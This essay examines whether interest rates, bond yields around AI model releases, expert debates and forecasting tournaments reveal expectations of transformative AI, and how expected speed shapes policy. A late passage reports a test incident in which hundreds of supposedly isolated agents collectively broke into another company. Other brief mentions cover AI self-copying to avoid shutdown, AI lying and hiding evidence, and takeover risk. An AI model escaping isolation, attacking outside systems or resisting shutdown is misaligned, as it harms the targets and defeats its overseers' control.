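Investors can lose far more money from a wrong forecast than survey respondents can. Their beliefs about growth should affect the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real rates would rise sharply if markets expected AI to transform the world soon.

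People who expect to be ten times richer in twenty years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, because an extra $1,000 would matter much less to them then than it does today. If most people think this way, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract savings. Expecting extinction also raises interest rates, because there is no point in saving if nobody will be alive to use the money.

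In the simplest textbook model, the real rate is

$$r=\rho+\eta g+h$$

where $g$ is the expected growth of consumption and $h$ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe after which savings are worthless. The other two terms come from Korinek and Suh's growth formula: $\rho$ is impatience, and $\eta$ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If $\eta$ is 1, an extra point of expected growth raises the real rate by one point.

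Some evidence supports this link. Chow and colleagues studied inflation-protected government bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. When real rates on these bonds were high, growth over the next 10 to 20 years also tended to be high. The sample is smaller than it looks, because a 20-year period that starts in 1999 shares 19 years with one that starts in 2000. Chow and colleagues also found a similar link using professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries.

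In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Low real interest rates are strong evidence that investors were not confident of explosive growth, but weaker evidence that they ruled it out. Suppose investors are certain that growth will be 2% for twenty years and then 30% for ten. With $\eta$ at 1, the yearly real rate on a bond that pays out in thirty years should be about eight percentage points higher than if growth stayed at 2%. If they see only a 50% chance of that boom, the rate should be two points higher, and if they see a 10% chance, just 0.3 points.

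The effect shrinks so quickly because the bond's value comes mostly from futures in which people still need the money. After the boom, people would be about eleven times as rich as without it, so the bond's payment would matter little to them. A 10% chance of that future therefore lowers the bond's value today by at most 10%, which is small when spread over thirty years. A rise of 0.3 points in interest rates would be very hard to distinguish from changes with other causes.

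We also can't tell from interest rates which of the two beliefs investors hold. Long-term bond rates would be low if investors doubted that AI would become very capable, but also if they expected very capable AI to add only a percentage point to growth.

### Objections to reading beliefs from prices

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. The argument from interest rates works if growth means more of the goods we already have. But AI might instead bring new goods, such as a treatment that adds twenty healthy years of life. Someone who expects to be able to buy that treatment in 2045 has a strong reason to save, and if many people did so, real rates would fall. Trammell's example of a new good that holds down measured growth also relies on the fact that people can run out of uses for old goods and still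 want new ones.

The gains may also go to a small number of people. If you expect AI to take your job and enrich the owners of AI companies, you might save more now, even though you expect fast economic growth. The textbook model leaves this out because it treats the whole population as one person with average income.

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth should raise companies' future profits, but the higher interest rates that come with it make those profits worth less today. Chow and colleagues show that the net effect on share prices can go either way, depending on how willing people are to delay consumption. A risk of extinction lowers share prices. High share prices for AI companies could also mean only that investors expect them to take profits from other companies.

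### Bond yields around new AI models

The newest study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, last revised July 2026), finds that yields on long-term government bonds, meaning the yearly return to someone who buys them, fell after major AI model releases. It covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. At some maturities the average drop was more than 0.1 percentage points, and it lasted at least six weeks. This does not fit the simple theory that yields should rise if a better model makes investors expect faster growth.

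The drop in yields often began before the release, perhaps because outside experts sometimes got to use the models early. It was concentrated around releases that brought good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi counted a release as good news if the median date for general AI on Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, moved closer around the release. When the date moved further away, yields fell by less, and the drop was not statistically significant.

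With only 30 dates, a few unusual weeks could create a false pattern. To test for this, Andrews and Farboodi excluded up to three releases at a time, controlled for other economic news, and compared the results with those for randomly chosen dates from the same years. The drop around the good-news releases remained, although in some checks it was no longer statistically significant.

If the textbook model is taken at face value, each release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. It would be odd for investors to see a better AI model and conclude that growth will be slower. They might have concluded that AI was becoming useful in ordinary ways and that a catastrophe was less likely, but it's hard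 to see why they would do so mainly when forecasters expected general AI sooner.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss three other explanations, all of which allow investors to expect faster growth:

- **Winners and losers.** AI makes people who own shares richer, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less.
- **More saving.** The gains go to wealthy people, who save a large share of their income and want safe places to put it.
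- **Safer government debt.** Growth from AI would bring in more tax, so investors accept a lower return on US bonds.

They can't tell which explanation is right. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a study by Björkegren that builds on their work, provides some evidence on the first two. It separates closed models, which only their owners can run, from open ones, which anyone can download. Yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open ones. We might expect this if closed models concentrate the gains among a few owners and open models spread them more widely, though the two kinds of model also differ in other ways. An average over all releases can therefore hide large effects in opposite directions.

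If all thirty drops had been permanent, they would have lowered long-term yields by about three percentage points in three years. Yields did not fall over that period, so either the drops faded after six weeks or other news pushed yields back up. Andrews and Farboodi's evidence is therefore stronger on whether investors react to new models than on how much AI has changed interest rates overall.

Technology firms' spending suggests higher expected growth than government bond prices do. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 paper by Wachter and Wachter, who used a model of the economy to work out what growth would justify the large US technology firms' investment in AI. Combined with the industry's own forecasts, that investment implies high expected GDP growth, with a great deal of uncertainty. The firms may simply be more optimistic than government bond buyers, just as the AI experts in the survey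 were more optimistic than the economists.

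## Why the gap persists, and how it shapes views on risk and policy

The two sides have argued for years and still disagree about as much as they did at the start. Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that each side has a ready explanation of why the other is wrong.

People who expect slow change have noticed that someone always predicts a revolution from the latest technology. Television and computers both inspired such predictions, and growth stayed at 2%. So when they hear how AI could build robots that build more robots, they can assume the story leaves out obstacles, as such stories usually do, without finding a specific mistake in it. People who expect fast change have examined particular bottlenecks, and none seems able to keep growth at 2%, or even 10%, so they think the other side is just assuming that bottlenecks will hold growth back.

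Either explanation lets people dismiss an argument without answering it. But Cotra says she is "partial" to the fast side and may not describe the other fairly. Two recorded debates let us compare her account with what sceptics themselves say. In one, both speakers assumed very capable AI and argued about growth. In the other, they mostly agreed about the economics and argued about when such AI would arrive.

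### Clancy and Besiroglu on growth

The first debate took place in spring 2023, between the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI. In *The Great Inflection?*, they assumed that AI could do most or all of the work people do, and asked whether growth would then run at ten or more times its usual rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance at 65% and Clancy at 10% to 20%.

Clancy only partly fits Cotra's description. He does cite the steady 2% growth of the past century. But he also accepts that growth has accelerated before, and that AI could restart the old loop between workers and ideas. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow it down, and he gives examples:

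- Crops take time to grow.
- An AI might learn a job no faster than an apprentice, because the job produces data only at that speed.
- Audiences pay to see human performers.
- Many professions require a licence.
- Rival advertisers and political parties would use AI to cancel out each other's efforts.

The fast side's complaint does apply here, because Clancy doesn't quantify any of these. Besiroglu answered several of them one by one. He argued that engineers who now launch one rocket, watch it explode and try a new design a year later could launch dozens of designs at once. He also argued that a scarce material would matter only if it was vital, even advanced technology offered no substitute, and nobody could increase its supply about tenfold.

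Clancy replied that he had never expected any single bottleneck to be enough. He expected some industries to run short of materials and others of time, data or permission, while those without such limits would become so cheap that they hardly counted towards GDP. Rebutting his examples one by one therefore doesn't refute his argument, but without numbers he can't show how much growth the bottlenecks would prevent. Later models by Jones and Tonetti and by Binder supply some of those numbers.

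By the end, Clancy was questioning how far reasoning can take us. He doesn't trust economic models far outside the conditions that economists designed them for. He added that if intelligence is too weak to predict a transformed world, a much more intelligent machine may change the world less than people expect. That last step is doubtful, because people built the modern economy even though nobody in 1800 could have predicted it.

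Besiroglu concluded that the evidence could reasonably support any probability between 25% and 75%, a range that includes his own 65% but not Clancy's 10% to 20%. Neither revised his estimate. Clancy suggested they meet again once GDP per person has tripled, which would take about 56 years at 2% growth or six years at 20%.

### Erdil and Barnett on AI's abilities

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett were colleagues at Epoch AI when they recorded a podcast in early 2025 about why their forecasts differed. They each estimated when growth would exceed 5% for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Barnett's estimate for 30% growth was 20 years or slightly more, but he was only 70% to 80% sure that growth would reach that rate even with cheap AI as good as people at everything.

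They agreed that most of the gains would come from AI doing ordinary work throughout the economy, and that a data centre full of brilliant researchers would add less than many people think. Erdil compared such researchers to Napoleon, who was said to be worth 40,000 soldiers to a French army, though ten Napoleons in the same army would not be worth 400,000.

They disagreed mainly about how many abilities AI still lacked. Barnett noted that within about ten years AI had mastered games, then language, and was now mastering mathematics and reasoning. If only three or four such areas remained, AI might master them all in another 10 to 15 years. Erdil replied that this progress had taken roughly a billion-fold increase in computing power. He expected a little more than a thousand-fold increase by 2030, which at the same rate would be enough for one more area. He doubted that this area would be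 agency, the ability to carry out a plan and adapt when something goes wrong.

This way of counting is very rough, since nobody has a complete list of the abilities that make up intelligence. The answer also depends on transfer learning, or how much training on one kind of task improves performance on others. Barnett was more optimistic about this. He said he seemed to agree with every limitation Erdil described but still expected companies to fix them soon.

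Erdil suspected that he and Barnett had simply started with different expectations. Before he knew much about AI, he might have guessed that 30% growth was 200 years away, while Barnett would have guessed late this century. Neither changed his forecast during the conversation.

But since a similar discussion in November 2023, Erdil's median estimate of the time until AI can do any remote job had fallen from 40 years to 30, mainly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected. In 2023 he had thought the leading companies might need ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reportedly passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, less than three years later. If revenue is the right measure, Erdil should probably move closer to those who expect fast progress.

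He also said rapid progress on agency would persuade him, such as AI getting much better at computer games it had never read about. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, is a fairly close match. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% under standard conditions. The best score in March was 0.5%. Puzzles are still much simpler than jobs, but this is the kind of trend Erdil said was missing.

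Erdil's explanation of the other side's error also differs from the one Cotra attributes to sceptics. He thinks people overrate reasoning and underrate experience, partly because stories about geniuses are more fun to tell. Before the Second World War, he says, the British government expected bombing to cause more casualties in the first few weeks than it eventually caused in the whole war. Officials hadn't foreseen that bombers would have to fly at night to avoid being shot down, and would then miss their targets. Clancy's doubts about economic models are similar, in that both men distrust long arguments about things nobody has tried.

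### A tournament and eight weeks of argument

A lack of dialogue may not explain the gap between the two sides, though Cotra thinks there could be more of it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested the effect of dialogue in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. As *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains, they had incentives both to forecast accurately and to persuade each other. They still disagreed widely about the largest risks.

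So in April and May 2023 the Institute brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried about it. They read, argued online and talked on video calls for eight weeks. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*:

| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
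| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, before the study | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the study | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Date when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |

"Powerful AI" here means AI that outperforms people at more than 95% of economically valuable mental work. The worried group's views shifted a little, but many participants said their views had changed for reasons other than the study's arguments.

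Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because each group could summarise the other's case well. However, one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's case left out the point that group's own summary began with, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Clancy had said almost the same about explosive growth, that one path leads to it and most do not. Each side treats the outcome it expects as the default and thinks the other would require an unlikely series of events.

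The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that other species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did when people reached new continents. The worried group gave more weight to arguments with many steps. The sceptics distrusted such arguments, much as Clancy and Erdil do.

A commenter on the study suggested that this has little to do with temperament. Anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while those who expect continuity can point to the record. Another commenter answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever makes them. Both points seem to me to describe the debate's structure correctly, but neither shows which forecast is right.

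### Few results before 2030 would settle it

The Institute also looked for questions whose answers would bring the groups closer together by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for a typical pair. Near-term economic effects mattered even less. As evidence, the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of AI seeking power or of new lethal technologies, while the worried group cared more about progress in alignment (getting AI to act as people intend).

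This explains the lack of agreement better than Cotra's account does. People can hold opposite views for years if they expect nearly the same events in the meantime. In July 2025, some of the people behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none.

They described their shared views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. All of them thought AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. So although GPT-6 Astra's score may be a reason for Erdil to change his mind, it doesn't help decide between these two camps.

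Cotra points out that the fast side expects the biggest acceleration once AI closes the full production loop, so clear evidence may come very late. She would like researchers to measure real output where people use AI most, such as a solar panel factory that has fully adopted it. In late 2023 she offered funding for new benchmarks and for other kinds of evidence, such as surveys and randomised trials. Many researchers applied to build benchmarks, but far fewer proposed anything else.

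### Ten years or thirty-five

According to Cotra, people who worry about catastrophe expect AI to overturn society within a few years at most, perhaps within months or even a week. They want to slow this change so that it takes about ten years. Accelerationists, who want faster AI development, expect the benefits to take 50 to 100 years to arrive and would like to cut this to about 35.

The two groups favour opposite policies, but their goals are much closer together than their forecasts. Someone who thinks the transition should ideally take 20 years should want to slow AI down if they expected it to take two years, and speed it up if they expected it to take 75. So we can't infer people's values just from the policies they support. *Why They Disagree* (2025) supports this. It analysed arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast and found that people disagreed mainly about causes and predictions,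 and less about morals. But podcast guests aren't representative, and a goal of ten years is still very different from a goal of 35.

The expected speed affects at least four areas of policy.

If a thorough safety test of a new model takes three months and AI is improving ten times as fast as before, AI makes two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress during the test. Companies plan to use AI to help check later AI, but Cotra thinks that having people check all of its work would slow everything down, while leaving some unchecked may give it the power to take over. She would use any early warning to move AI labour from improving AI to protecting people from it. If change takes decades instead, regulators have time to learn from accidents, as they did with cars and aircraft.

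**Concentration of power.** If AI makes research ten times as fast, a company that gets there six months before its rivals can make five years' worth of ordinary progress in that time. Cotra worries that such a company could keep its best systems to itself. Besiroglu also warned that if AI made most labour nearly worthless, workers would lose their bargaining power, and the people who gained from AI could shape the rules. Slow adoption would give competitors and governments more time to respond.

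Whether retirements could absorb the jobs lost to AI depends on how quickly the losses come. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year. If AI eventually takes over half of today's jobs, that is 1.4% of jobs a year over 35 years, which retirements alone could in principle cover. Over ten years it is 5% a year, and over two years it is 25%. Even the ten-year transition that people worried about AI hope for would force many workers to change jobs or stop working.

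**Public budgets.** Fast growth would make existing debts easier to carry. A government debt equal to one year's GDP that stays constant after inflation would fall to 82% of GDP after ten years of 2% growth, and to 39% after ten years of 10% growth. But governments rely heavily on taxing wages, and wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's main AGI scenario. A government could lose much of its revenue during a boom unless it found other things to tax. With slow growth, the main problem is still paying for an ageing population.

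### Whether people who expect speed worry more

Cotra thinks that how fast people expect AI to change the world correlates very strongly with how much they worry about it. The Institute's paired study fits this. Both groups expected powerful AI this century, but the sceptics thought it would take centuries longer to become the main force shaping the future. Some of them argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long list of tasks would still need people. The two groups saw similar chances of severe harm over 1,000 years, so they disagreed largely about timing.

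This evidence is weaker than it looks. The study had only 22 participants, and the Institute chose them because they disagreed about risk. Staff at the study's funder and others in the effective altruism community recommended the worried experts, who may share other beliefs too. The question about AI replacing people as the main force also describes an outcome close to the catastrophe itself, so some correlation between the answers was almost guaranteed. A better test would ask a broad sample about economic growth and about risk separately.

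The 2022 tournament offers a little more support. Nine of the 11 sceptics in the later study were superforecasters, and in the tournament superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* forecasting tournament gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the results AI actually achieved:

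| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. But *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both also overestimated progress in climate technology, so forecasters don't always underestimate new technology. These results are a reason to trust the experts somewhat more about AI's abilities, but they provide little evidence about growth or catastrophe.

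The correlation also has clear exceptions. Barnett thinks AI will probably cause explosive growth, but he and Erdil reject the usual arguments that it will turn against humanity. They expect millions of AI agents to work for different owners, with no single AI in charge. In early 2025, Erdil saw no sign that making AI behave well was difficult.

Later evidence has undermined that claim. METR (August 2026) investigated a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. About 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. The incident shows that agents can go badly wrong together, though not that AI will take over, so having many agents is not a safeguard in itself.

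Amodei is a different kind of exception, because he expects AI to compress a century of biology into a decade and looks forward to the results, but also wants the industry to slow down. Kapoor and Narayanan expect slow change and still support several kinds of regulation. How fast people expect change to come affects which policies they support, but so do their views on whether AI will follow instructions, who will control it and whether regulation works.

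### The 2026 dispute over pace

In September 2026 this disagreement became a public argument among industry leaders. Amodei wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement, the software feedback loop, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

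ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also accept outside evaluators. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". This fits Cotra's description of people who expect a very fast transition and want to stretch it out. It also makes sense for outside evaluation to come before a slowdown. A company can let in evaluators without losing its lead, but if it slows down alone, a rival can overtake it.

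Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that the whole industry didn't need to slow down and noting that Meta had delayed one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Delaying individual models works well if each company can find and fix problems before release, but less well if the danger comes from systems companies use internally or if competitors don't wait.

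President Trump went further by rejecting AI guardrails, as Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026) reports. He later said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Yet he appears to expect AI to change a lot, since on 29 September he and six technology companies signed an agreement that the White House called an accord on "Super Intelligence". People can expect an enormous transformation and still oppose slowing it, for example because they want their own country to achieve it first. Cotra's two groups leave out this position, which may matter more to policy than either of them.

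It has been much easier to agree on checks for AI than on its speed. The accord is voluntary but includes internal controls and an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

### Policies that both camps accept

The *Common Ground* statement shows the same pattern. Its authors disagree about whether AI will transform the world within a decade, but Asterisk lists many policies that they all support:

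- AI companies should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test their systems during and after training.
- The law should give whistleblowers more protection.
- Governments should hire people who understand AI and can follow its progress.
- Present AI systems should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Using AI more widely in the economy is generally good, partly because people learn about its strengths and weaknesses.

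Both camps also agree that nobody has solved alignment and that a secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous, though their reasons for some of these views differ. Kapoor and Narayanan think other controls can manage much of the risk even if alignment remains imperfect. *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will fail once AI is far more capable than people, and so treats alignment as essential. The two camps could therefore support the same audit law and still disagree about whether it was enough.

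Cotra's proposals for transparency are more specific. She wants companies to publish their best internal benchmark scores every three months, whether or not they release a product. She also wants to know how much of their code AI both writes and reviews, because when AI does both, people no longer slow the work down. And she wants reports of serious incidents, such as an AI lying about something important and hiding the evidence. Companies have good reason to resist some of this, since the figures could help competitors or worry investors.

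She thinks publishing the information would be better than giving it only to a government office, which might have too few experts to interpret it or too little influence to raise the alarm. She says it would be especially persuasive if a well-known sceptic like Narayanan looked at the data and concluded that an intelligence explosion had begun. He and Kapoor have said that their view of AI as a normal technology will have failed if, within the next decade, someone develops and deploys AI that can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply.
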